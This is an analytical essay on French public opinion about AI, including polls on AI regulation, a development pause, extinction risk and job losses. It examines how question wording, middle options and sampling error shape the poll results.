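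Agreement across parties suggests that people are not just repeating their own side's line, and it means a government could tighten the rules without attacking any party's voters. But it is also what one would expect when a question mentions no trade-offs. Political scientists call an aim that nearly everyone shares, such as less crime, a *valence issue*. Parties argue about who can deliver it, and disagreement about the aim itself appears only when someone proposes a particular tax or prison. French parties have hardly begun to argue about what the country should give up for AI safety, so nobody knows whether the consensus would last if they did.

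### From a majority to a mandate

CeSIA concludes that France has a "democratic mandate" to lead on AI safety. To support this, it cites a finding broader than its own poll, that citizens in every G7 country consider the existing law inadequate. Its request was fairly modest. It wanted France to use its 2026 G7 presidency to pursue the international consensus on AI safety that France had already announced it would work towards. At the time, even the Trump administration was reportedly considering government approval of models before release.

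The polling is good enough for that purpose. Nothing in it suggests that voters would resent a French push for international limits, and most would probably welcome one. Macron's call in September for an international organisation was a partial step towards this. If "mandate" means an instruction to slow AI down, the evidence is much thinner, because the missing half of the responses on pace could go either way. A poll also cannot replace an election in which candidates have explained the choice and its drawbacks. But by that standard the government has no mandate for acceleration either, since no French election has been decided by the pace of AI. If ministers dismiss the 42% as a mere poll result, they cannot treat the 8% as consent.

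CeSIA's evidence that policy departs from public opinion is mixed. CeSIA points to the Digital Omnibus, an EU package that France supported. It delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, by nearly two years. The delay is hard to reconcile with the views of the 62% who put safety, rights and ethics first. It has little bearing on the fear of losing control, which 75% share, because the AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models under separate rules. CeSIA also doubts that the European Commission will enforce the law against American companies, because it has been slow to punish the big online platforms.

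"Ignored" is also too strong if it means that nobody in government asked the public. The AI ministry was a partner in a Make.org consultation that ended in October 2025 and drew 33,922 participants. Its title was *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (How can AI improve French lives while limiting the risks?). Someone who thinks AI should slow down or stop would have to dispute that question before answering it.

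That winter, the CIANum, the official advisory council on AI and digital technology, held a more open public consultation on what it should work on in 2026. Respondents were divided between enthusiasm and anxiety, and wanted caution. The English summary, *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, reports that 61% regard dependence on foreign technology as a critical threat, a concern closer to the government's case than to CeSIA's. Because respondents volunteered, their answers are weak evidence of national opinion. Many of them asked for citizens' assemblies. Unlike respondents to an online poll, members of these assemblies hear from experts and debate the costs before they vote. France has held national assemblies on climate and on the end of life, and the government dropped or weakened many of the climate assembly's proposals.

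## The case that the French are divided and want rules, not a halt

In September 2026, the Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy argued in the online magazine Social Europe that continental Europeans use AI, see its benefits and want rules for it, but have not fully decided what they think of it. CeSIA's argument, by contrast, assumes that most French people have made up their minds. If Dessewffy is right, a government that both builds and regulates AI may not be defying public opinion, because that opinion is not yet settled.

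His evidence is a survey by the pollster Mandate, which questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In France, 44% gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about AI's merits, as did 41% to 45% in Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary. Across continental Europe, 35% said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 46% in Britain and 50% in the United States.

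Dessewffy's article does not give the French sample size, interview dates or question wording. If Mandate split its interviews evenly, it questioned about 1,550 people in France, and the margin of error on the 44% would be about 2.5 points for a random sample. More importantly, the 35% is a continental figure, and France may be well above it. In autumn 2025, YouGov published a poll of seven EU countries in which the French were the most sceptical: 44% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 31% a positive one. In Spain, 50% expected a positive impact. France was also the only one of the seven where more people thought AI would hurt the European economy (36%) than help it (22%).

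The share of French people who take neither side on AI depends a good deal on the question. It was 25% when YouGov asked about society, but 44% in Mandate's survey. People may find it easier to predict what AI will do than to judge its merits, or the two questionnaires may have offered different ways of avoiding a choice.

In August 2025, YouGov also asked about general attitudes to AI in nine countries, including France and four English-speaking countries. In each, between 33% and 40% of people were neither positive nor negative. That supports Dessewffy's claim that many of the French are neutral. But he also says that the public has formed a view in the English-speaking countries and has not on the continent. YouGov's results suggest that people in both places are about equally likely to be neutral, and that those who do take sides are more negative in the English-speaking countries.

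### How the options change the result

The Elabe poll of June 2026 for the Hauts-de-France region offered no neutral answer on whether AI is a good thing. According to Luo (2026), in *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显* ("French survey shows public clearly divided on AI"), 54% of respondents called AI a threat first and foremost, and 45% called it an opportunity. When pollsters let people answer "both", the picture is very different:

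| Poll | Positive | Negative | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster17, April 2023: progress or danger for humanity | 8% | 28% | 51% both, 6% neither, 7% don't know |
| Cluster17, February 2025: progress or threat | 49% | 25% | 26% neither |
| Elabe, June 2026: opportunity or threat | 45% | 54% | 1% gave neither answer |
| Ifop, July 2026: opportunity or risk for democracy | 5% | 40% | 38% both, 17% neither |

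Both Cluster17 polls were for the weekly magazine *Le Point*. *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) had 2,242 respondents, and the second poll had about 1,540. Cluster17 rewrote the question between the polls, which may explain why the share answering "progress" rose sixfold in under two years, to 49%. In 2023 it asked whether AI and text generators like ChatGPT were progress or a danger "for humanity". In 2025 it asked about AI in general, dropped "for humanity", replaced "danger" with "threat" and removed the options "both" and "don't know". If four fifths of the people who answered "both" in 2023 had chosen "progress" once "both" was removed, the share would have reached 49% without any change of opinion.

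A little algebra shows how much a forced choice can hide. Suppose that a share $b$ of the population sees AI only as a threat, and a share $m$ has mixed views or none. If a fraction $\lambda$ of this second group picks "threat" when it has to choose, the published figure is

$$T = b + \lambda m.$$

In Cluster17's 2023 results, $b$ is 28% and $m$ is 64% (everyone who answered "both", "neither" or "don't know"), so $T$ could be anywhere from 28% to 92%. Elabe's 54% requires a $\lambda$ of only about 0.41, so the French could have given that result in 2026 without being any more worried than in 2023. They may have become more worried, but these two polls can't show it.

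The value of $\lambda$ depends heavily on how the question is worded. Someone who dreads AI can still admit that it is technical progress, but would find it harder to call it an opportunity. This may partly explain why the positive answer won by 24 points in Cluster17's second poll and lost by nine in Elabe's.

Middle options have their own bias. "Both" is often a popular answer, but some people choose it because they believe both things and others because it takes no thought and commits them to nothing. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries and found that medians of 42% were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited.

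But a middle option shrinks the optimistic camp more than the worried one. In Cluster17's 2023 poll, people who saw only danger outnumbered those who saw only progress by more than three to one. In Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people for the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République, the ratio was eight to one. Ifop's question was about democracy, in a questionnaire about the use of AI in the presidential campaign, so respondents probably had faked videos in mind. Even so, very few French people are purely enthusiastic when they can give a mixed answer, which the near-tie in Elabe's poll does not show.

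### Mixed views are not missing views

Dessewffy combines people who answered "neutral" with those who answered "don't know" and concludes that they have not made up their minds. Cluster17's first poll counted "both progress and danger" separately from "don't know", and its results suggest that different people give the two answers. Among respondents with at least five years of higher education, 63% said AI was both and 3% did not know. Among those without the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, 35% said "both" and 11% did not know. If "both" were mainly a way of avoiding the question, the people who knew least about AI should have chosen it most.

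The second poll shows what the mixed views may consist of. Cluster17 asked whether AI was an opportunity or a threat in five fields:

| Field | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% | 7% |
| Industry | 59% | 17% |
| Education | 28% | 39% |
| Culture | 17% | 49% |
| News and information | 16% | 60% |

Most people readily took a position on AI in each field, and they took opposite positions on hospitals and news. Someone who welcomes AI in one and fears it in the other has to answer "both" to a general question about AI. If the pollster doesn't offer that answer, the poll will record the person's view of whichever field came to mind first.

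Surveys can also ask about hope and fear separately. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that increasingly the same people feel both. This result is global, but it fits the French ones. "Divided" is therefore misleading if it suggests two hostile halves, since much of the division is within individuals.

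Opinion also divides by class. In 2023, 37% of manual workers saw AI only as a danger, compared with 13% of managers and professionals. Cluster17 interpreted this as another sign of a split between an optimistic elite and a pessimistic working class, although only 14% of managers and professionals called AI simply progress, while 64% said "both". Marine Le Pen's voters were more likely than Jean-Luc Mélenchon's to see only danger (44% compared with 23%), which is consistent with Dessewffy's view that left-wing hostility to AI is mostly British and American.

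### What "regulate" leaves open

On policy, Cluster17 asked the same question in both polls, so the results are comparable:

| What should happen to AI's development? | April 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate it | 80% | 74% |
| Leave it free | 6% | 14% |
| Prevent it | 8% | 5% |
| Don't know | 6% | 7% |

These are the best French figures for the "rules, not a halt" reading. Fifteen times as many people wanted to regulate AI as wanted to prevent it, and opinion had moved slightly in the government's direction. The rise in "leave it free" is far larger than sampling error would explain if the samples were random. The poll also breaks down the results by party, which CeSIA's article does not. In 2025, 87% of Socialist voters and 65% of voters for the far-right Rassemblement National wanted regulation. The main exception was Reconquête, a smaller far-right party, at 46%, though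 the group was probably too small for a precise result.

However, "regulate" is also a middle option, and it can mean anything from a label on artificial images to an international treaty with inspectors. The AI Act was already law by February 2025, so respondents who were happy with the existing rules would have chosen "regulate", as would those who thought them far too weak. A minister can therefore reasonably cite the 74% as support for current policy, and CeSIA can cite it as support for red lines.

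"Prevent its development" is also much stronger than anything on the political agenda. Even Pause IA asks only for a pause. Someone who wants to suspend work on frontier models for two years, while doctors and factories keep using existing models, would have little reason to tick "prevent". Support is many times higher when pollsters describe something closer to that proposal. Levy reported that 48.3% would suspend development of the most powerful models, and CeSIA reported that 42% wanted AI in general to slow sharply or pause.

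The French can therefore oppose a halt to AI and still be close to evenly split on a halt to its most advanced forms. Dessewffy writes that a total ban would be "bad politics to run on", which is probably true, but voters might react differently to a narrower ban. Rules and a halt are also not entirely separate options, since a suspension backed by law would itself be a rule.

### Mixed feelings and a wish for caution

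The main objection to this reading is that people can be ambivalent about a technology and still be clear about how carefully they want others to handle it. Most people think well of medicines but would not let a manufacturer skip the trials. Ambivalence may even make caution more attractive, because someone unsure whether AI will do more good than harm has a reason to want time to find out. The same person also has a reason to regret delayed benefits, so the argument does not settle how long they would be willing to wait.

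In YouGov's autumn 2025 poll, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each of the seven EU countries surveyed, including France, said it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI". Between 11% and 20% preferred free development with less regulation. So a majority of the French were willing to accept slower development in return for effective rules, although the same survey found them split on whether AI would be good for society. Earlier that year, at the Paris summit, Macron had said that Europe needed to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", by which he meant lighter rules and more investment.

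Elabe's 46% to 43% split between strong and balanced rules is compatible with this, since many people who would have sided with the regulators in YouGov's poll probably chose Elabe's moderate option. Elabe's other results, which Xinhua reported, also suggest that the public wants to live with AI on certain conditions. In that poll, 68% thought mastering AI would be a central skill in the future, and 75% wanted schools to teach children about its limits and biases.

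Across the polls, between 6% and 20% of French people want AI left largely alone. Roughly half want strict rules even if these hold back innovation somewhat, and that share may be higher when the only alternative is deregulation. The rest want rules but hope they won't limit innovation much. The public wants less restriction than campaigners describe, but more caution than a policy of acceleration offers, unless ministers can show that the existing rules are already enough.

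Dessewffy writes that the real gap is between "publics that already want regulation" and institutions that have not acted on it. His article therefore gives little support to the claim that French policy already matches public opinion. He rejects the idea of a public backlash against AI, but he agrees with CeSIA that governments lag behind their voters.

The French had mixed feelings about AI, and most did not share the government's spending priorities. In the first week of February 2025, days before the Paris summit, Cluster17 found that 27% thought France should invest in AI as a priority, while 73% thought other sectors mattered more. The second answer was easy to choose, since respondents could think of hospitals or schools. Renaissance, Macron's party, was the only party with a majority of voters in favour of putting AI first, at 56%, compared with 12% of La France insoumise's voters.

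Dessewffy thinks Europe still has some time before its publics make up their minds. The following month, Camille Putois argued in *Le Grand Continent* that time was already running out. Putois's *L'IA a gagné les marchés* (2026), which draws on a seven-country poll by the consultancy FGS Global, says that public rejection of AI is taking root and that political leaders, traditionally more favourable, are turning against it too. Ipsos, however, says public attitudes have changed little since the jump that followed ChatGPT's launch. For France, the best way to find out would be to repeat Cluster17's 2023 question and see whether the 51% who answered "both", an option Cluster17 had removed when it returned to the subject in 2025, have started to choose a side.

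## How many French people think AI could destroy humanity

Someone with mixed feelings about AI may still believe that it could kill everyone. The London research firm Public First asked about that directly in a poll for the news outlet POLITICO. It surveyed 2,094 adults in France and more than 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain, online, from 13 to 15 September 2026. The firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group (GZERO Media, 2026).

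In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Levy gives the breakdown:

| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | France |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 12.2% |
| Significant | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26.6% |
| No risk | 6.3% |
| All other answers | 31.4% |

Ten times as many people saw at least a moderate risk as saw no risk at all. Far fewer, 35.7%, rated the risk above moderate, calling it significant or almost certain.

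Levy does not say how the remaining 31.4% answered, but the American results allow a good estimate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% of Americans said the risk was very small or nonexistent, so the scale had at least one answer between "moderate" and "none". Another 63% saw a moderate risk or more, which leaves about 15% who presumably did not know. If the same share of the French were unsure, about 16% of them chose "very small", which brings the total for French sceptics to about 23%. Even if nobody in France was unsure, the sceptics would be 37.7%, well below the 62.3%.

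The answer scale probably raised the headline figure slightly. According to press reports, respondents could choose from three answers for a moderate or greater risk, but only two for a lower one, "very small" and "none". Someone who thought the risk was low, but not very small, had no obvious answer and may have chosen "moderate".

Sampling error is a minor problem here. For a random sample of this size, the margin on the French result would be

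$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.623\times 0.377}{2094}}\approx 0.021,$$

or about two points either way, which gives a range from 60.2% to 64.4%. The ".3" in 62.3% amounts to six people. The published margin for the American sample, 2.2 points, is exactly what the same formula gives for 2,064 people and a result of 50%. Bias in the online panel could be larger, but it would have to overstate worry by more than 12 points before the French majority disappeared.

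### France and the other five countries

The French and American results are remarkably similar. The American figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a news agency report that the Pakistani newspaper carried on the day POLITICO released them:

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 12.2% | 17% |
| Significant | 23.5% | 20% |
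| Moderate | 26.6% | 26% |
| At least moderate | 62.3% | 63% |
| Pause development | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue development | 33.4% | 31% |
| AI leaders' warnings are sincere | 49.2% | about half |
| The warnings are marketing | 25.4% | 26% |

The only clear difference is that Americans were almost five points more likely than the French to think destruction almost certain. The margin of error on that difference is about two points. The French were more likely to choose "significant". Similar shares chose one of these two answers, 35.7% in France and 37% in the United States.

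Loupia reports that Germans and Spaniards were markedly less likely than the others to see at least a moderate risk, but does not give their percentages. On this question, France is closer to the three English-speaking countries than to Germany and Spain. This is more consistent with YouGov's autumn 2025 poll, in which the French were the most sceptical of seven EU countries, than with YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, which put France in the more positive western European group.

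Germany also shows that people can want slower AI without expecting extinction. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) ("Large majority for a pause in AI development"), published on a German Protestant news site a few days after the POLITICO poll, reported that a large majority of Germans backed calls to slow AI down. The headline uses "pause" where the text uses "slowing", and French headlines blurred the same distinction with *ralentir*.

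### A pause, and falling behind

Public First asked people to choose between two positions on the most advanced AI systems. In the American version, one was that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In France, 48.3% chose the pause, 33.4% chose to continue and 18.3% chose neither.

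The phrase "good enough" presents a pause favorably because it reassures people that they would keep the tools they already have and lose only improvements they have not seen. The opposing position could mention only future benefits. As reported, neither position specified who would stop, for how long, or what would happen if China did not.

The answers were much closer when Public First brought in national competition by asking whether people would accept France falling behind in exchange for more responsible and safer AI. On this question, 42.6% accepted and 40.2% refused, reducing the cautious side's lead from 14.9 points to 2.4.

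A lead of 2.4 points is a tie. The margin on a gap between two answers is wider than the margin on either of them, because both come from the same people. If chance brings in a few too many people who would accept falling behind, it tends to leave out people who would refuse, so the errors push the gap in the same direction. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in a random sample of $n$ people, the margin on the gap is

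$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}.$$

With shares of 42.6% and 40.2% among 2,094 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.9 points on the gap. The true gap could plausibly range from a six-point lead for safety to a lead of one or two points for keeping up. The same formula gives 3.8 points for the pause question, so the 14.9-point lead on that question is real. Support for a pause was 48.3%, with a margin of about two points, so a bare majority is possible, although the measured share fell short of one.

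In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind, ten points more than in France and well outside the margin of error of about three points on the difference. Britons and Canadians were not markedly less likely than the French to see a risk to humanity, but they were more willing to accept a loss of national standing for the sake of safety. Years of speeches in France about dependence on American technology may partly explain the difference, but the poll can't confirm that, and Britain and Canada have their own worries about American firms.

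Many French people who see a danger must therefore have rejected the cautious answer on policy. Even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw at least a moderate risk, 14% of adults would still see such a risk and not choose a pause, which is more than one in five of those who see the risk. The same subtraction for falling behind gives almost 20% of adults, or nearly a third of those who see the risk. These are minimums, and the true numbers are probably higher, since some people surely want a pause for other reasons.

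Public First also asked what people thought of AI leaders who warn that their technology could kill everyone. Of the French respondents, 49.2% thought the warnings were sincere, 25.4% thought they were marketing, roughly as Mistral's Arthur Mensch had suggested in June, and 25.4% gave neither answer. So at least 13% of adults saw a moderate risk or worse without saying that the warnings were sincere.

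### Men, women, voters and the young

The widest split is between men and women. Levy reports that 50.3% of men refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31% of women. With about a thousand of each, the margin of error on the difference is around four points, so the 19-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The two figures are consistent with the overall 40.2% if women made up 52% of the sample, about their share of French adults.

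It is less certain how the other women answered. If men and women were equally likely to have no opinion, about 52% of women but only 33% of men would accept falling behind. The country would then be tied overall even though most women were on one side and half of all men were on the other. If women were more often undecided, which is common in polls on technology, men and women would disagree less.

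Political differences were smaller. Among voters for the Nouveau Front populaire, the left-wing alliance formed for the 2024 parliamentary election, 55.8% wanted a pause, compared with 50.6% of voters for Ensemble, Macron's coalition, and 48.4% of voters for the far-right Rassemblement National. If each group had about 400 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be roughly seven points. The 7.4-point difference between the left and the far right would just exceed that margin, but the differences between Macron's voters and the other two groups would not.

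Nineteen months after the Paris summit, half of Macron's voters wanted to pause the most advanced AI models. A Cluster17 poll just before the summit had found that his party was the only one with a majority of supporters in favour of making AI an investment priority. Someone can want France to spend more on AI and also want the leading laboratories to stop for a while, but a government could not count on its own voters to oppose a pause.

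All three groups were at or above the national figure of 48.3%, so abstainers and supporters of other parties, taken together, must have been below it. Some of them may prefer to continue, but abstainers may also be more likely to have no opinion on AI.

In the United States, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. This gap was about twice as wide as the one between the French left and far right. Still, more of Trump's voters wanted a pause than wanted to continue (40%), although Trump had rejected a slowdown on the first day of interviews. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think destruction almost certain.

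Among French people aged 18 to 24, 55.3% wanted a pause, more than in any other age group. Only 4.8% of them never use AI, compared with 22% of all French adults. Their first place is uncertain, however, because they make up about a tenth of the adult population, so the poll probably reached only about 200 of them, with a margin of error of nearly seven points. The top group in a poll also usually owes some of its lead to chance. It is safer to say that young people were no keener than older people to continue AI development without a pause.

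The 25 to 34 age group stood out for distrust, with 34.2% thinking the warnings were marketing, nine points above the national figure. The gap probably exceeds sampling error, since the margin for a group of about 300 is five or six points. People of that age are often heavy users of AI and new to the job market, but nothing in the published results explains their suspicion.

### What counts as a moderate risk

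No one can calculate a probability of extinction, according to *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), an article from the Quebec science news agency Pieuvre that also insists the risks of AI are real. Public First sensibly offered respondents words instead of numbers, but people attach very different numbers to the same word.

The 26.6% who chose "moderate" have no common estimate of the risk. Someone who believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a figure that was in the French press that month, could reasonably call the risk moderate because it will probably not happen, or significant because of what would happen if it did. Another person might choose "moderate" with a chance of one in a thousand in mind. Some people who chose "moderate" may therefore be less worried than some who chose "very small".

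The question, as reported, also set no date for AI "eventually" destroying humanity. One person could take that to mean within ten years and another to mean in the very distant future, and only the first is likely to want a government to act this year.

"Almost certain" is harder to misunderstand, and 12.2% of the sample, about 255 people, chose it. Careless clicking can't account for this. Even if one respondent in ten had picked one of the six answers at random, that would have added less than two percentage points. But it is hard to believe that one French adult in eight goes about daily life expecting human extinction. Some probably meant it literally, while others chose the strongest answer available to express anger or dread.

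Many respondents had also never considered the question before. Political scientists call answers that people make up on the spot for a pollster *non-attitudes*. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* highlights the large group of French people who gave a neutral answer or none on AI's merits, which suggests that many answers to this question could have been non-attitudes. Such answers still show which way people lean when the subject comes up, but they are likely to change with the news.

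### A lasting belief or a reaction to the news?

Public First began its interviews on Sunday 13 September, after several days of alarming news about AI. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI development was out of control. Landymore reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On 10 September, the French news site Atlantico published *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), which asked what to make of a one-in-ten chance of elimination by AI. On 12 September, Amodei appealed for slower progress.

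The survey's question about whether AI leaders sincerely believe that their technology could kill everyone implies that those leaders have warned of it. If respondents saw that question before the one about risk, it could have added to the effect by pushing their answers up.

An American experiment suggests that this sort of influence is weak. In 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI might end humanity, after questions that mentioned a pause and fears of profound risks. It then asked another sample without those earlier questions, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Respondents no longer had to assume that AI could end humanity. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned in the second version.

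News coverage can have a larger effect. In 2016, when YouGov first asked British respondents to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023) reports that the figure jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT's rise and a widely reported statement by AI experts. This fits with the other YouGov finding, because weeks of headlines give people more new information than a few sentences in a questionnaire.

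If September's headlines raised the French result by the same ten points, it would have been about 52% in a quieter month. This is only a rough illustration, because choosing AI from a list of possible catastrophes is harder than agreeing that it carries some risk. Still, it suggests that the news could have enlarged the majority but not produced most of it.

American polls show a similar pattern. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is within two points of the September 2026 result, despite more than three years of AI progress. But the wording was different, and spring 2023 was also a period of public warnings, so concern may have been at a peak both times. On 2 October 2026, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human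 Survival* (2026) reported a figure about ten points above POLITICO's. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two weeks. The wording more likely explains the gap, because "could threaten" is a weaker claim than "moderate risk".

Even before the September warnings, a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. Germans had been less inclined to see the risk, but two months after Amodei's appeal, Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) ("Germans want more AI safety") found that just under half thought AI could wipe out humanity and 92% wanted an emergency stop switch for every AI system. Bitkom represents the German digital industry and has no obvious reason to exaggerate such fears. Most of its respondents also saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

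The earlier evidence for France is less direct. In April 2023, 79% of Cluster17's respondents chose an answer that included danger for humanity, either alone or along with progress. In Ipsos's survey *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle*, 60% of respondents said they were afraid of what AI would do to the world they live in, and 50% feared its effect on themselves and their families. Yet 66% had confidence in the opportunities it would bring, and 74% agreed that nobody could really say what its impact would be. In the OpinionWay poll for CeSIA in spring 2026, three quarters of respondents were worried about losing control of certain AI systems.

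None of these questions mentions extinction. A "danger for humanity" might be mass unemployment or the end of trustworthy news, and losing control of "certain systems" might mean a failed power grid. The answers therefore can't show that six in ten French people already saw a moderate risk of extinction before September 2026. But they do make it unlikely that Amodei and Coxon frightened a previously unworried public in a single week. Most French people already had a general sense that AI could go badly wrong on a large scale, and it would not have taken much to persuade them that this might include extinction.

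Many of the French people who told Public First that AI might destroy humanity may have more immediate worries about AI, as many Britons did in 2023. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that in the week of that year's Bletchley summit, when the British press was full of warnings about humanity's future, only 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society.

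## Which dangers worry the French most, from jobs to loss of control

The government says it is dealing with AI's current harms before turning to catastrophes that may never happen. If the public fears those harms most, ministers can reasonably claim to share its priorities. Jobs are a good first test because pollsters have asked about them since 2023 and the government has a detailed answer.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

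In June 2023, Toluna Harris Interactive polled 1,000 people aged 18 to 65. Lévy, Reich and Ollivier (2023), in *L’intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail*, report that 51% saw AI as more of a danger than an opportunity for the world of work, while 37% saw it as more of an opportunity. People were less worried about themselves. Only 38% saw a danger to their own career, 31% saw an opportunity and 31% saw neither. The gap came mostly from people over 34:

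| Age | AI is a danger to work in general | AI is a danger to my own career |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 38% | 40% |
| 25–34 | 43% | 38% |
| 35–49 | 55% | 43% |
| 50–65 | 56% | 34% |
| All | 51% | 38% |

In the oldest group, 42% answered "neither" about their own career, and many could expect to retire before AI changed their job much. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, were clearly worried for themselves, about as much as for workers in general, though their exact figures are uncertain because the poll probably reached only about 130 of them.

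Respondents also expected AI to benefit employers much more than employees. 61% called it an opportunity for employers, and 31% called it one for employees. This complicates the government's argument about productivity, because people can agree that AI can make companies more efficient, as 77% did, and still expect the companies to keep the gains.

In the 2025 edition of the digital barometer, a survey published by several public bodies, including the telecoms regulator, 62% of the French saw AI as a risk to employment, according to *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l’emploi ?*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026). This is not evidence that fear has grown since the 2023 poll, because the questions differed and the 2023 results varied widely with the wording. In 2023, the worried share was 49% when the question was about employment and human resources,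 51% when it was about the world of work, and 82% when people only had to agree that AI can eliminate jobs.

In YouGov's nine-country survey of August 2025, between 45% and 66% of respondents, depending on the country, thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 16% to 27% of people in work were worried about their current job. More were worried about their future career. In France and the four other western European countries, the share was 21% to 28% overall and 23% to 38% among those aged 18 to 29.

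People can reasonably expect heavy job losses and still feel safe in their own jobs. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who predicted losses would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who expected to keep their jobs. But the difference between worrying about jobs in general and worrying about one's own probably matters politically, since people tend to press a government harder over their own job.

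The French are not unusual in their pessimism about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a 37-country Pew Research Center survey that also found pessimism about economic inequality. Concern about AI was most widespread in rich countries. Pew finished its spring interviews in France and 35 other places on 13 May 2026, so the warnings of that September probably did not affect the result.

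A European Commission survey of 18 member states, also from spring 2026, found that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated people (reported in Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). The French poll of 2023 differs slightly on class. People in lower-status occupations were hardly more likely than those in higher-status ones to see a danger to their own career (43% against 40%), but clearly less likely to see an opportunity (29% against 38%).

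### What the government offers workers

The Treasury paper is the fullest official account of AI and jobs, although it carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the ministry's position. Chopard and colleagues review recent studies, most of which find no clear effect on total employment, and add that companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway.

The picture for young workers is less reassuring. Employment in French IT services fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the loss of workers aged 15 to 29 more than accounts for the fall. *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from the national statistics institute Insee, reports falling IT employment in the United States as well. Unemployment among French people aged 15 to 24 rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the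 year to early 2026. AI may have contributed, but a weak economy also tends to harm young workers most.

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ so much that they hardly help. Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI run from 5% to 60%, and "exposed" includes jobs that AI would improve. One French estimate is that generative AI could automate 3.8% of work content now and up to 16.3% within two to five years. At a hearing in April, the Assemblée nationale's social affairs committee asked economists what to expect and whether anyone could predict it (*Compte rendu n° 62*, 2026).

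The government has responded mainly by promoting training and AI adoption. Under *Osez l'IA*, it aims to train 15 million professionals by 2030, about half of all workers in France. Its France 2030 investment plan also helps adapt courses to the needs of digital industries. Chopard and colleagues argue that investing in AI itself protects jobs, since firms that adopt it early should win business from foreign rivals and hire more people, while countries that lag behind will lose out.

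They are also more hopeful about France's position than Mouabbi and Stumpner, who used a stricter measure of AI use. According to the Treasury, 18% of French firms used AI in 2025, below the European average of 20%, but the French share had risen eight points in a year and the European average six.

Even if adoption is good for employment overall, it may do little for the people who lose their jobs. Teaching a telemarketer to use a chatbot is not much help if the company then needs half as many telemarketers. Those who lose their jobs need to retrain for another occupation, and perhaps to move. The Treasury's economists cite a simulation in which France's benefit from industrial robots was reduced by 40% because workers were slow to make such changes, and they want policies that identify the workers who would find it hardest to retrain. However, the target of 15 million only counts people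 trained, so it could be met without anyone at risk finding a safer job.

Ducellier (2026), in *Les employés français plutôt optimistes face à l’IA*, reported in October that between a fifth and a third of employees under 45 had received no AI training, and that half had no clear guidance on what to do with the technology. They were still fairly optimistic, particularly the youngest. In 2023, 78% of people who wanted to use AI at work said they needed training. A November study by the consultancy AlterNego, described in Le Monde Informatique's *IA au travail* (2026), found that collective support and explicit rules also matter to employees.

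People want the training the government is offering, but the supply is patchy. None of these surveys measured whether people think training is enough, and someone can want a training course and still expect to be laid off. Ministers are also offering faster adoption to people who see adoption as the danger. Ministers may be right that slower adoption would eventually lead to more job losses, but that argument is unlikely to persuade a worker whose employer has just replaced them with software.

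### Why high scores do not make a ranking

Jobs are only one of the dangers that French pollsters have asked about:

| Danger | Share worried | What respondents said | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 85% | It is concerning | June 2023 |
| Invasion of privacy | 84% | It is concerning | June 2023 |
| Breach of copyright | 84% | It is concerning | June 2023 |
| AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons | 78% | They are worried | Spring 2026 |
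| Losing control of certain AI systems | 75% | They are worried | Spring 2026 |
| Job losses | 62% | It is a risk | 2025 edition |
| France's dependence on the United States and China | 53% | More a danger than an opportunity | June 2023 |

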